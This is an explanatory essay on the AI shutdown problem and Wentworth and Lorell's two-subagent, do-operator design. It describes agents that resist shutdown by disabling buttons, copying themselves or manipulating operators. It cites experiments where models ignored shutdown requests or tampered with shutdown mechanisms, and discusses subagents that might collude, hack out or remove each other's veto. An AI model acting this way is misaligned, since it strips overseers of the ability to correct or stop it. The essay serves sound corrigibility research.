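# Two-Subagent Negotiation Designs for the Shutdown Problem

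## What problem is the shutdown button meant to solve?

The shutdown problem in AI safety research is how to build a capable artificial agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, and that neither prevents nor causes the press. In this literature, an agent is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. In January 2024, the researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell published *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, an attempt at a partial solution in which the AI consists of two negotiating parts. One plans as if the button will certainly stay unpressed, and the other plans as if it will certainly be pressed. This unusual design mostly makes sense as a response to the failures of more obvious ones.

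An AI agent that understands its situation and can act in the wider world could resist being shut down. It could disable its off-switch, copy itself to a new server, or make promises and threats. Even without a survival instinct, it would usually have a reason to do so, because a switched-off agent achieves very little. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on this point: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A lot of existing software doesn't pose this problem. Thornley gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind. MuZero presumably doesn't know that people could turn it off, and it has no means of stopping them, so whether it shuts down depends only on what people want.

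If programmers could give such an agent exactly the goals they had in mind, it would shut down whenever they wanted it to, and nobody would need a button. The button is for when they get the goals wrong, but that is also when the agent's goals are most likely to give it a reason to stop anyone from pressing it.

Some current models keep working after being told to stop. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into the coding tasks of seven models and gave the models a way to check that a request was genuine. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply 11.7% of the time on one set of tasks, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%. That experiment measures only obedience, so an agent that talked its operator out of ever sending the request would get a perfect score. In a separate 2026 experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues caught some models tampering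 with the shutdown mechanism to finish a task. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) thinks such evidence is still far too thin to support predictions about catastrophes. That seems right, but the theoretical problem doesn't depend on those predictions, because it arises for any agent that can influence its own button.

### The toy problem

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues reduced the problem to a model simple enough to analyze with algebra. Wentworth and Lorell use almost the same model.

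A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is if the agent takes the action. For example, an action with an even chance of an outcome worth 10 and an outcome worth 0 has an expected utility of 5, so an expected-utility maximiser would choose a guaranteed outcome worth 6 instead. The scale is arbitrary, because doubling every number or adding 100 to all of them changes none of the agent's choices. This causes trouble when two utility functions are combined.

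In the model, the agent takes a first action, and the programmers then either press the button or leave it alone. The agent observes which they did and takes a second action. Soares and colleagues count three timesteps because they include the observation, while Wentworth and Lorell count only the two actions. A single action can be very large, such as a month of work that includes writing and launching other programs.

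Each state of the button has its own utility function. The first, u1, rewards the ordinary task, and the second, u2, rewards shutting down. The model assumes that the programmers already have both, which is a strong assumption. They don't fully trust u1, since it is only their first attempt to specify what they want, and u2 is harder to write than it looks. Soares and colleagues imagine an AI that is ordered to shut down halfway through constructing a building. It could drop control of the heavy machinery at once, which might endanger people nearby, or it could take down what it has built, which would keep parts of the AI running for days. Solving the toy problem would not settle which it should do. Soares and colleagues also don't expect anyone to use these particular buttons in real systems. Shutdown is the crudest form of correction, and they study it because it shows the difficulties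 of correcting an agent in a simple case.

### Why an agent that switches goals manipulates the button

The obvious design is an agent that maximises u1 if the button stays unpressed and u2 if someone presses it. This agent obeys once it observes a press, because shutting down is then the best way to maximise u2.

The trouble comes earlier, at the first action, when the agent doesn't yet know which standard will apply but can affect which one does. Take some invented numbers. Just getting on with the work yields 10 units of u1 if the button stays unpressed, and leaves an even chance of a press. The agent could instead spend some effort on talking the programmers out of pressing, which costs 1 unit and cuts the chance of a press to 10%. Or it could spend the same effort on alarming them, which raises the chance to 90%. What it does depends on how many units the programmers happened to assign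 to a successful shutdown:

| First action | u1 if unpressed | Chance of a press | Expected utility if shutdown is worth 5 | If worth 10 | If worth 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just work | 10 | 50% | 7.5 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Talk the programmers out of it | 9 | 10% | 8.6 | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| Alarm the programmers | 9 | 90% | 5.4 | 9.9 | 14.4 |

If shutdown is worth 5, the agent accepts a loss to prevent the button press, and if shutdown is worth 15, it accepts a loss to cause one. On its own, u2 is equivalent in all three cases, because rescaling a utility function doesn't change which actions maximize it, but the combined agent behaves very differently.

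Soares and colleagues prove the general version. If an action gives up some u1 and lowers the chance of a press, the switching agent prefers it to behaving normally whenever the value of shutdown is low enough. If the action raises the chance instead, the agent prefers it whenever that value is high enough. Causing the press can be harmful even though the agent ends up switched off, because an agent that can't reach its own button has to get the programmers to press it, and doing something frightening is a good way to get them to.

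In the table, the agent leaves the button alone as long as shutdown is worth between 7.75 and 10.25, but fixing the value at 10 may not keep it in the safe range, for two reasons. First, the range depends on how much utility the agent loses by manipulating the programmers. If it loses 0.01 instead of 1, the range shrinks to roughly 9.98 to 10.00, and a very persuasive agent would presumably lose little. Second, the value at which the agent is indifferent to shutdown changes with its circumstances. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that starts out indifferent might later win the lottery, which would make carrying on worth more than shutting down and give it a reason to prevent shutdown. After a run of bad luck, it would rather have the button pressed. Earlier methods, known as utility indifference, try to keep the two options equally valuable as circumstances change by adjusting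 the agent's utility so that it gains nothing from influencing the button.

Thornley gets a similar result for a wider class of agents than expected utility maximizers. He gives the agent three options, Leave, Prevent and Cause, which differ only in the probability that the button ends up pressed. Under a few conditions that look fairly innocent, an agent that prefers the unpressed outcome chooses Prevent, and an agent that prefers the pressed outcome chooses Cause. He also argues that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer one of these outcomes, and that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to affect the button later.

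One of Thornley's conditions is that the agent cares only about what results from its choice, and not about whether it tampered with the button along the way. Thorstad notes that some natural replies reject this condition, such as the proposal to penalize tampering itself. Soares and colleagues considered such penalties and objected to them. A penalty needs a definition of tampering or deception, and an agent that still stands to gain from changing the programmers' minds has an incentive to search for ways of doing so that the definition doesn't cover. They argue that building a system that runs this search is a mistake even if the search finds nothing. They compare it to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. These objections don't prove that penalties can't work, but they explain why later research looked for agents with no incentive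 to manipulate.

### What a solution has to do

The button must also work on child agents, meaning any successors, copies or helper systems that the AI creates. If the AI writes software to run a fleet of construction machines, and that software ignores the button, then shutting down the original AI doesn't achieve much. Soares and colleagues call child agents "subagents", but from here on that word has only Wentworth and Lorell's meaning, which is a part inside the AI that has its own utility function.

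Here is the full list, with the items that Wentworth and Lorell set out to satisfy:

| Requirement | Example of a failure | Does the 2024 proposal take it on? |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the button | The agent sees the press and carries on | Yes |
| Do not manipulate the button | The agent talks the programmers out of a press, or provokes one | Yes |
| Pass both properties on to child agents | The agent writes machine software that ignores the button | Yes, including children of children |
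| Keep the button working | A wire breaks and the agent neither mends it nor tells anyone | No, expressly left out |
| Otherwise do the task | The agent sits idle | Not a stated aim, but u1 is there to provide it |

Soares and colleagues split the ban on manipulation into two items, a ban on preventing a button press and a ban on causing one. Their formal list of five items leaves out the requirement that the button keep working. That requirement falls under their broader notion of corrigibility, which means that an agent tolerates or assists correction in general. Nayebi (2026), a workshop paper from January, still restates the list of five as the definition of corrigibility. Thorstad drops the ban on causing a press, arguing that an agent whose actions are heading for catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown.

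The third and fifth requirements are in tension because making every child agent responsive to the button takes time and effort that could have gone into the task. It isn't clear how much effort an agent should put into this, but there should be a limit. Without one, the agent would use up resources checking and rechecking that it could still shut down if asked.

Leaving out the fourth requirement is a limitation. In the discussion under *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, a commenter asked whether the part of the AI that plans for a press would at least veto removing the button, and the reply confirmed that it would not. The hope is only that the other part won't bother to remove a button that it treats as certain to stay unpressed. The people who press the button get no special protection either, since the mechanism itself does not penalize a plan that would kill them as a side effect. Even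 if the proposal works as intended, someone still has to protect the button and the operators by other means.

### Reading a barometer and moving its needle

The proposal depends on a distinction between two ways of supposing that something is true. The standard illustration, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997), is a barometer. Low air pressure makes the barometer fall and also brings storms, so a low reading is a reason to expect a storm. Pushing the needle down by hand gives no such reason, because the reading then no longer depends on the air pressure.

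Seeing the low reading and updating on it is called conditioning. Pushing the needle is an intervention, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes it with the do-operator: do(X = x) means setting X to x from outside, which cuts X off from its usual causes while everything downstream of X works as before. Some numbers show how far apart the two can be. Suppose the pressure is low on 20% of days. On those days the needle falls with probability 0.9, and a storm comes with probability 0.9; on all other days each has probability 0.1. Then

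P(storm | needle low) ≈ 0.65, but P(storm | do(needle low)) = 0.26,

and 0.26 is just the share of days that have storms anyway. (The figures are those of a worked example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), moved from migraines to the weather.)

The same distinction applies to the shutdown button as to the needle. Programmers tend to press the button when something has gone wrong, so an agent that conditions on a press should conclude that something probably has. An agent that plans under do(pressed) does not draw that conclusion. It also treats the button's state as fixed from outside, so nothing it does can change the chance of a press. Under do(unpressed), the press probabilities in the earlier table no longer matter. Just working is worth 10 and persuading the programmers is worth 9, so the effort of persuading them brings no benefit.

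Conditioning on an unpressed button would give the same answer in that small example, but it fails when the agent can make the button's state depend on its own good or bad luck. Soares and colleagues found this problem with one of the indifference methods. They suggested counterfactual reasoning as a possible fix but left the details to future work. Wentworth and Lorell build on the same idea, with one subagent planning under do(unpressed) and the other under do(pressed).

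## How is the two-subagent agent built?

In *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, a 2023 post, Wentworth argued that no single utility function would make an agent do useful work and still leave its button alone. His argument uses three outcomes: poor work with the button unpressed, good work with the button unpressed, and a shutdown after a press. A useful agent will spend resources to turn poor work into good work, so good work must have a higher utility than poor work. An agent that leaves its button alone won't spend anything to swap either kind of work for a shutdown, or a shutdown for either kind of work, so the shutdown must have the same utility as both. That is impossible, because good work and poor work have different utilities. The agent should instead have no preference between pressed and unpressed outcomes, while still having preferences among the outcomes within each group.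 Decision theorists call such preferences incomplete.

A committee whose members each hold a veto can have incomplete preferences even if each member has an ordinary utility function, because the committee makes a change only when no member objects. Wentworth had already argued for committees as a model of agents in general. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he described Nate Soares's objection that the members would sign contracts with one another that filled in the missing preferences until the committee acted like a single utility maximiser. So a committee on its own probably doesn't solve the shutdown problem. In 2023, Wentworth suspected that causality was somehow the key, and the 2024 design incorporates causality through the do-operator.

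### Two objectives and a veto

In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, Wentworth and Lorell number the two subagents 1 and 2, but descriptive names are easier to keep apart:

- The continuation subagent maximises E[u1 | do(unpressed), observations].
- The shutdown subagent maximises E[u2 | do(pressed), observations].

E stands for expected value, and the subagent takes everything after the bar as given when it compares actions. It conditions on its observations in the ordinary way, while the do-operator sets the button's state. If the AI sees that its operators look worried, both subagents can conclude that something has probably gone wrong, but neither concludes anything about the button, because each treats the button's state as fixed.

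At each timestep, the AI takes an action only if both subagents agree to it. If either vetoes, the AI takes a default action instead, which would be the disagreement point in bargaining theory. The obvious default is to do nothing.

Wentworth and Lorell also assume that the AI contains some machinery that lets the subagents negotiate and enforces their contracts. Without enforcement, a subagent that regretted its promise about the second action could use its veto when the time came. Both subagents have to be strong, idealised reasoners, so that neither overlooks a good deal. The default also can't be the best possible outcome for either subagent, because that subagent would then have no reason to agree to anything else.

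In the toy problem, a full run then goes like this:

1. The subagents negotiate over the first action, and over who will control the second.
2. The AI takes the first action they agree on, or the default if they don't agree.
3. The operators press the button or leave it alone.
4. The AI observes the button and takes its second action, following whatever contract the subagents made.

Wentworth and Lorell don't specify how the subagents reach agreement. A few days later, A.H. tried one standard rule in *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem* (2024). Nash bargaining picks the option with the highest product of the two subagents' utilities. A.H. set the shutdown utility to zero whenever the agent keeps working after the button is pressed. This makes the product zero however well the work goes, so the agent shuts down.

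But this agent still has a reason to manipulate the button. A.H. used ordinary probabilities instead of do-operators, so the agent, like the switching agent, can usually gain by changing the chance of a press. A.H. didn't intend this to refute the 2024 proposal, and Wentworth replied that the do-operators were the main thing missing. That seems right, and it shows that bargaining between two goals doesn't stop an agent from manipulating its button unless the design also uses do-operators.

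### What the agent is supposed to do

Wentworth and Lorell make three claims about this agent, and they argue for them informally.

They expect the subagents to make a button bet, a contract under which the continuation subagent gives up all control over the second action if the button is pressed, and the shutdown subagent does so if it isn't. The continuation subagent plans as if the button will certainly stay unpressed, so it expects to gain full control without giving anything up. The shutdown subagent is just as sure of a press, so it likes the contract equally well. Once the AI has observed the button, the subagent that kept control chooses the second action alone. The AI therefore maximises u2 after a press and u1 otherwise, which is what obeying the button means in the toy problem. This isn't yet a proof, since the subagents could also sign other contracts.

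The bet also avoids a problem with the objectives. A subagent that plans under do(unpressed) has no obvious way to plan for a world in which it has just seen someone press the button. Under the bet it doesn't need to, because it has no control over the agent's actions once the button is pressed.

Wentworth and Lorell next claim that the first action must be at least as good as the default for both subagents, by each one's own standard, since otherwise one of them would veto it. This veto is how the design deals with child agents. A child agent that only maximises u1 and resists being switched off would presumably do worse than the default on u2, so the shutdown subagent would block it. They note that the AI could still build a child agent that only maximises u1 if it somehow did no worse than the default on u2, and they think that would be reasonable.

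Finally, Wentworth and Lorell claim that the agent won't try to manipulate the button. Both subagents plan as if nothing in the world affects the button's state, so neither expects to gain by manipulating it. They are less confident about this than about their other claims. They worry that bets with outside agents, who hold ordinary beliefs about the button, might give the AI an incentive to influence it.

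### A worked example

Suppose the AI runs a construction site, and its default action is to wait and change nothing. The table gives invented scores (not from Wentworth and Lorell) for four possible first actions. Each score also accounts for the second action. The button bet would lead each subagent to expect to control that second action, so the continuation subagent controls it in the u1 column and the shutdown subagent controls it in the u2 column.

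| First action | u1 under do(unpressed) | u2 under do(pressed) | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait (the default) | 0 | 0 | Both subagents prefer plain work |
| Work, and keep the ability to shut down | 6 | 2 | The subagents choose it |
| Work, and talk the operators out of pressing | 5 | 1 | Both subagents prefer plain work |
| Build a child agent that ignores the button | 10 | -10 | The shutdown subagent vetoes it |

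The 2 in the u2 column means that the shutdown subagent would rather work than wait. This preference makes sense if the site starts out with machines that can't stop safely on command. If the AI waits and then shuts down, it leaves the machines in that state. If it works for a month and gives them a proper stop function along the way, it can shut down more cleanly at the end. Without some advantage of this kind, the shutdown subagent would have no reason to let the AI do anything.

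The child agent is software that runs the machines without a stop function, which speeds up construction. The continuation subagent likes this option best. The shutdown subagent prefers the default because it expects the button to be pressed, and the child agent would keep the machines running anyway.

Neither subagent would veto talking the operators out of pressing, because 5 and 1 are both better than 0, but both prefer plain work. The continuation subagent is sure that nobody will press the button, so persuasion would only reduce its building by 1 unit. The shutdown subagent is sure that the press will come whatever anyone says to the operators, and it would rather spend the effort on the stop function. Frightening the operators into a press would fail for the same reasons. The switching agent in the earlier example did one or the other, depending on how the programmers had scaled u2.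 Here, multiplying the whole u2 column by 100 changes nothing, because plain work is still the best acceptable option for both subagents.

The AI works for a month and keeps its ability to shut down. If the operators then press the button, the shutdown subagent takes over and brings the machines to a safe stop. If they don't, the continuation subagent takes over and building continues.

This result depends on the subagents having to pick a single row. Suppose they can also agree to roll a die, building the child agent on a six and doing plain work otherwise. That gamble is worth about 6.7 to the continuation subagent, which is more than plain work. It is worth exactly 0 to the shutdown subagent, the same as the default, so that subagent has no reason to veto it. If the child agent scored -1,000 on u2 instead of -10, the largest acceptable chance of building it would fall to about 0.2%, but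 not to zero.

Whether the subagents would agree to such a gamble depends on their bargaining power, meaning how much the agreed plan favours one of them, out of the plans both accept. Wentworth and Lorell would probably give the continuation subagent most of the bargaining power, so that people can see what the system does when it mostly pursues u1. In this example, that would make the subagents more likely to agree to the gamble.

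The site still needs software for its machines, and both subagents could accept a child agent that follows u1 if the button stays unpressed and u2 if someone presses it. This extends their bet on the button to the child. A commenter on the proposal doubted that this would work for copies of the AI. Both subagents are certain about the button, so they might not bother to copy the parts that transmit its signal. The reply was that both want an accurate reading, because each expects the true reading to be in its favour, and a faulty signal could only take away control that it thinks it has already won.

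### What Wentworth and Lorell assume away

The proposal keeps the toy problem's assumption that both utility functions already exist. Wentworth and Lorell hope that u1 can at least be fairly simple. It doesn't have to capture everything that people value, because the programmers could try out a rough goal, see what happens, and use the button if they don't like it. This makes u2, the shutdown goal, critical, since it has to work while the programmers are still experimenting with u1.

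In the example, the veto stops the child agent only because u2 scores it at -10. If u2 only measured whether the AI's original computer had switched off, the child agent might score as well as plain work, and neither subagent would object to it. Soares and colleagues similarly noted that, in their own model, the shutdown utility of an agent that can build successors has to depend on what it built at the first step as well as on its final action.

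The subagents also need a shared and correct definition of a button press. Suppose an operator pushes the button but a broken wire stops the signal from reaching the AI. If the shutdown subagent counts the push and the continuation subagent counts the signal, both have won the bet and both claim control. If the definitions are swapped, both have lost. Even if the subagents agree on a definition, it might differ from what the operators mean by pressing the button. The AI would then keep its contract and still not shut down when someone wanted it to. The do-operator also has to fix the same event that the operators have in mind. These definitions have to stay shared and correct as the subagents learn and revise their models of the world. Wentworth and Lorell count these among the standard alignment problems that their proposal doesn't try to address.

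The last big assumption is that the subagents stay inside the negotiation. Both are capable reasoners with their own goals, and only the system around them makes them ask for each other's consent. Wentworth and Lorell note that a subagent might hack its way out and act in the world independently, but don't offer a way to prevent it. Another commenter pointed out that the subagents would have a motive to eliminate each other before the shutdown button is pressed, to remove the other's veto. In the construction site example, the continuation subagent gets 6 if it respects the shutdown subagent's veto and 10 if it finds a way around it.

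## Why would the subagents bet on the button instead of colluding over it?

Even if the two subagents stay within their negotiation, they could defeat the design by colluding. Each can trade its consent to the other, and their deal might include changing the state of the button. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) describes this problem, in which contracts turn a committee into a single utility maximiser.

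### How a committee trades away its disagreements

The original argument used pizza toppings, and the numbers in this version are invented. Two people share a pizza, and each can veto any swap. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about anchovy.

| Topping | First person's utility | Second person's utility | 0.4 × first + 0.6 × second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 0 | 0.8 |
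| Pepperoni | 3 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Anchovy | 0 | 3 | 1.8 |

The kitchen sends out a mushroom pizza 25% of the time and an anchovy pizza 75% of the time. If it's mushroom, the waiter offers to swap it for anchovy. If it's anchovy, the waiter offers to swap it for pepperoni. If two people judge each offer as it comes, the first will veto the swap to anchovy and the second will veto the swap to pepperoni. On average, the first person gets a utility of 0.5 and the second gets 2.25.

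They can do better by signing a contract before the pizza arrives. They agree to always accept the swap from mushroom to anchovy, and to roll a die over the swap from anchovy to pepperoni, accepting on a one or a two. The chance of ending up with anchovy is still 75%, but the other 25% is now pepperoni instead of mushroom. The first person's average rises to 0.75 and the second's to 2.5. The die is necessary because if they always swapped anchovy for pepperoni, the second person would average only 1.5 and would refuse to sign.

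After signing the contract, the pair acts like one person with the utilities in the last column. That person is indifferent between anchovy and pepperoni and prefers both to mushroom. Before the contract, the pair had no settled preference between anchovy and anything else.

Thornley objected that this argument assumes a "myopic veto" rule, under which the committee judges each offer in isolation. In the discussion under *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley describes two other rules that agents with incomplete preferences could follow. They could work backwards from the last choice, or settle on a plan at the start and stick to it.

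This is a fair objection to the claim that such agents must waste opportunities. It's less reassuring about the contract, because a committee that plans ahead would probably choose the contract as its plan. Thornley accepts that agents who stick to a plan will act as if they had completed their preferences when they face sequences of offers like these. He doubts that this would do harm in his own later proposal, because the agent there already strictly prefers not to resist shutdown, and such trades only add preferences between options where the agent had none, without reversing existing ones.

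### The same trade with a shutdown button

An agent that gives up resources to get better outcomes within each state of the button, but never to switch states, has what Wentworth calls a revealed preference gap. The preferences are "revealed" because an observer infers them from the agent's choices, whatever rule it follows internally. A cleverer decision rule therefore helps only if it produces the gap in the agent's behaviour.

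A contract like the one about pizza would close the gap. One commenter on Wentworth's post gave an example with a 10% chance of a very good outcome with the button unpressed, a 40% chance of a worse outcome with it unpressed, and a 50% chance of a press. A trade could raise the chance of the very good outcome to 40% and cut the chance of the worse one to 10%, while leaving the chance of a press at 50%. The agent could do this by getting the button pressed in three quarters of the cases that would otherwise have the worse outcome, and by preventing the press and doing good work in three fifths of the cases where a press was coming.

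Another commenter asked why anyone should mind this trade, since the overall chance of a press hasn't changed. The answer was that people want to choose when to press the button. The trade makes the agent cause presses they don't want and block presses they do want, and equal numbers of each don't make either acceptable.

Wentworth worked much of this out in an exchange with Sami Petersen. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) had defended agents with incomplete preferences against the charge that they choose plans that are worse by their own standards. He proposed that the agent pick any currently acceptable plan that was not clearly worse, at an earlier point, than another currently acceptable plan. He proved that an agent using this rule avoids sequences of choices that foreseeably leave it worse off. He also argued that the agent's preferences don't end up complete,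 and proved limits on how far they can become complete when new options turn up unexpectedly.

Petersen illustrates the point with a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off toward the hay, its destination is predictable. But it could have gone either way at the start, so he doesn't think the mule has acquired a preference for hay.

Wentworth replied, in the discussion under Petersen's post, that this is not reassuring if the options are "pressed" and "unpressed". An agent that picks one of them arbitrarily and then pursues it will manipulate the button, either by making sure that someone presses it or by stopping the operators from doing so.

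Wentworth then modelled a simplified version of Thornley's proposed agent as two subagents. One always prefers the button pressed and the other always prefers it unpressed, and each cares how well things go only in the button state it prefers. He worried that the two would trade, so that the agent would cause a press when the pressed outcome was unusually good and prevent one when the unpressed outcome was unusually good.

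Petersen replied that his results were about a single agent and didn't rely on subagents, and he still maintained that the preference gap survives. He agreed that collusion looked like the major initial hurdle to building such an agent out of subagents. The disagreement about single agents remained unresolved, but the 2024 proposal uses subagents, so it has to deal with collusion.

### Why the do-operators stop this trade

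In Wentworth's 2023 model, each subagent wants the button to be in a particular state and can make that state more or less likely, which gives them something to trade. In the 2024 design, each subagent plans as if the button is certain to be in its preferred state, so it has no reason to offer the other subagent anything in exchange for help with that.

One commenter on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* thought that the subagents would collude anyway. Suppose that someone has entered the AI in a lottery for paperclips, which u1 values. Winning would give it a lot of paperclips and also make it harder to shut down. The commenter reduced this to three equally likely cases:

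- The AI doesn't win, and the operators press the button. Both utilities are 0.
- The AI doesn't win, and the operators leave the button alone. Both utilities are 0.
- The AI wins and gets control of the button. Here u1 is 6 and u2 is -6.

The subagents have to agree in advance on what the AI should do with the button if it wins. The first two rows of this table show the commenter's calculation. The other two use the do-operator instead, assuming that a case without a win is worth 0 in either button state.

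| What the subagent calculates | AI presses the button after a win | AI leaves it unpressed after a win |
|---|---|---|
| E[u1 given unpressed], by conditioning | 0 | 3 |
| E[u2 given pressed], by conditioning | -3 | 0 |
| E[u1 given do(unpressed)] | 2 | 2 |
| E[u2 given do(pressed)] | -2 | -2 |

With conditioning, each subagent averages over only the cases where the button ends up in the state it assumes. If the AI leaves the button unpressed after a win, the win counts towards the continuation subagent's average and drops out of the shutdown subagent's. Both averages go up, so both subagents favour a plan that manipulates the button.

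With the do-operator, each subagent averages over all three cases and overwrites the button's state in each. The chance of a win is one third whatever the AI plans to do with the button, so neither average changes. If controlling the button had any downside, both subagents would oppose it. The commenter accepted the reply that the calculation had used an ordinary conditional instead of the do-operator.

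This covers trades between the two subagents, but not the bets with outside agents that worry Wentworth and Lorell.

### Why both subagents like the button bet

The subagents can still make contracts about what the AI will do after it has seen the button. Suppose the AI has three options for its second action. Building at full speed is worth 10 to the continuation subagent and 0 to the shutdown subagent. Shutting down is worth 0 to the continuation subagent and 10 to the shutdown subagent. Building slowly, with the machines ready to stop, is worth 6 to each.

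If the subagents had to choose one of these without referring to the button, slow building would be an attractive compromise. With the button bet, the AI builds at full speed if no one has pressed the button and shuts down if someone has. Both subagents expect to get 10 from this bet, so they prefer it to slow building, which would give them 6 each.

The argument doesn't depend on those numbers. When the continuation subagent evaluates a contract, only the instructions for an unpressed button affect its expected utility. If those instructions are anything other than "maximise u1", the subagents can improve the contract for the continuation subagent without making the shutdown subagent worse off by its own estimate. In the same way, they can improve any contract that doesn't say "maximise u2" after a press. So for a given first action, the only contracts that can't be improved this way are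 those that give the continuation subagent full control if the button isn't pressed and the shutdown subagent full control if it is.

The bet is free only in the subagents' own estimates. One of them will in fact lose all its control over the second action.

The bet also depends on the subagents making different assumptions about how likely a press is. If both thought a press was 50% likely, and each got nothing when the other won, the bet would be worth 5 to each. They would then prefer slow building, and the AI would build slowly whether or not anyone pressed the button.

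The do-operators remove the gain from influencing the button. They also give the subagents a reason to bet on it, because they set it differently for each subagent. Two subagents that only had different ordinary beliefs about the button would still bet on it, but they might also try to affect the result.

### The theorem about betting

The mathematician Andrew Critch had proved a general version of the betting result seven years earlier, in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), while studying how two nations or companies with different beliefs could share control of one AI system. Critch and Russell presented the result again in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), where they called the parties that the AI serves its principals.

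Their example has two principals, Alice and Bob, whose robot will divide a cake. Each gets 30 units of utility from a whole cake, 20 from half, and 0 from none. They don't care what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it's red and to Bob when it's green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

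A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities can't give both of them an expected 27. It always gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is above two thirds, gives Bob the whole cake if her weight is below one third, and splits the cake if her weight is in between. At exactly one third or two thirds, two options tie and the robot could use the colour to choose between them, but Critch and Russell show that either Alice or Bob would still get less than 27.

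Their theorem describes how the weights have to change. It concerns policies, which are complete plans for what to do after every possible series of observations. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for the other. The theorem says that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when, for some pair of starting weights w1 and w2, it picks each action to maximise

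w1 × P1(observations so far) × E1[u1] + w2 × P2(observations so far) × E2[u2].

P1 and E1 are the probabilities and expected values under the first principal's model of the world, and P2 and E2 are those under the second's. P1 and P2 give the probability of the agent's observations given the actions it has taken. So the agent judges each principal's utility using that principal's own beliefs, and multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that principal gave to what the agent has seen.

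Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Only the ratio matters, so these weights are equivalent to 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 27, compared with 20 for splitting it and 3 for giving it all to Bob.

The proof is short:

1. The agent can choose between policies at random, so the pairs of expected utilities that it can achieve form a convex shape. Any point on the Pareto-optimal edge of this shape maximises some weighted sum of the two expected utilities.
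2. That weighted sum is also the expected utility of an imaginary single agent. This agent thinks that a hidden coin toss decided which principal's model of the world is true, and also which principal's utility function counts. The weights are its probabilities for the coin.
3. As the imaginary agent makes observations, it updates its beliefs about the coin by Bayes' rule. This multiplies each weight by the probability of the observations under that principal's model.

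There is no real coin, and neither principal has changed their mind about what matters. Critch stresses that the shift in priorities isn't an extra assumption. Principals who refuse to agree to it forgo gains they could have had without losing anything.

If the principals have the same beliefs, they give every observation the same probability, so the ratio of the weights never changes. This special case is an older result by the economist John Harsanyi, and it matches the example in which both subagents thought a press was 50% likely and built slowly regardless.

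Each subagent in the two-subagent design uses the AI's ordinary model of the world, with the button's state fixed from outside. The continuation subagent gives probability 1 to seeing an unpressed button and 0 to seeing a pressed one, and the shutdown subagent does the reverse. After a press, the weight on u1 is multiplied by 0 and the weight on u2 by 1, so the AI maximises u2 alone as long as both weights started above zero. The starting weights still affect the first action, but not which subagent controls the second.

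The theorem also shows why the subagents shouldn't simply condition on the button's state, because principals bet on everything they disagree about. Suppose the operators look worried before 90% of the times they press the button and 10% of the times they don't. If the u2 subagent conditioned on a press, it would give worried faces a probability of 0.9, and if the u1 subagent conditioned on no press, it would give them 0.1. Starting from equal weights, an AI that saw worried faces would then put 0.9 on u2 and 0.1 on u1, and might start to shut down before anyone had touched the button. With do-operators, both subagents give worried faces the same probability, so the weights change only when the AI observes the button or one of its effects.

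### Would 99.99% certainty be enough?

A commenter on the 2024 proposal asked whether it would still basically work if the subagents were 99.99% sure about the button instead of 100%, and if not, which part relied on certainty. The reply dealt with the commenter's other questions but not this one, though the answer follows from the theorem.

Suppose someone has pressed the button, and shutting down is worth 10 more units of u2 than carrying on. The last column shows how much extra u1 the AI would have to get from carrying on before it ignored the press. I made up these cases for illustration, and in each one the subagents are equally confident in their own sides.

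| Each subagent's confidence | Starting weight on u1 | Weight on u1 after a press | Extra u1 needed to ignore the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.1 | More than 90 |
| 99.99% | 0.5 | 0.0001 | More than 99,990 |
| 99.99% | 0.99 | About 0.01 | More than 1,010 |
| 100% | Anything below 1 | 0 | No amount is enough |

So 99.99% certainty would be enough if the possible gains in u1 were small enough. That isn't safe to assume for an AI with ambitious long-term plans, because it might gain an enormous amount of u1 by carrying on. The third row is also a concern because Wentworth and Lorell would probably give the continuation subagent most of the bargaining power. With complete certainty, none of this matters for the second action.

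Obeying the button therefore relies on the subagents being certain of its state, or on near-certainty and limited stakes. Not manipulating the button relies on them treating its state as set from outside. They could also do this with a probability of 99.99%, by planning as if a random process that nothing in the world can influence sets the button to their preferred state 99.99% of the time. Neither would then gain by trying to change the odds. But if 99.99% were an ordinary belief about what the operators will do, the continuation subagent would have a small incentive to eliminate the remaining 0.01%, and it might act on that incentive if enough u1 were at stake.

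### The theorem's conditions

Critch and Russell assume that the principals know the agent's policy and one another's beliefs, that each knows the other knows this, and so on. They call this assumption critical. In a real negotiation, Alice might change her mind about the cake on learning that Bob disagreed. The theorem applies only once both have heard the other's view and still don't want to change their own. This condition is hard for two governments to meet, but it seems easier for the subagents. They have the same observations, and they disagree about the button because the designers built them that way, so neither can learn anything from the other's certainty.

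The other conditions are more technical:

- Both principals' models must allow the same actions and observations over the same finite number of steps. The toy problem has only two actions, so this is easy to satisfy.
- The agent must remember everything that it has observed and done, since its current weights depend on its whole history.
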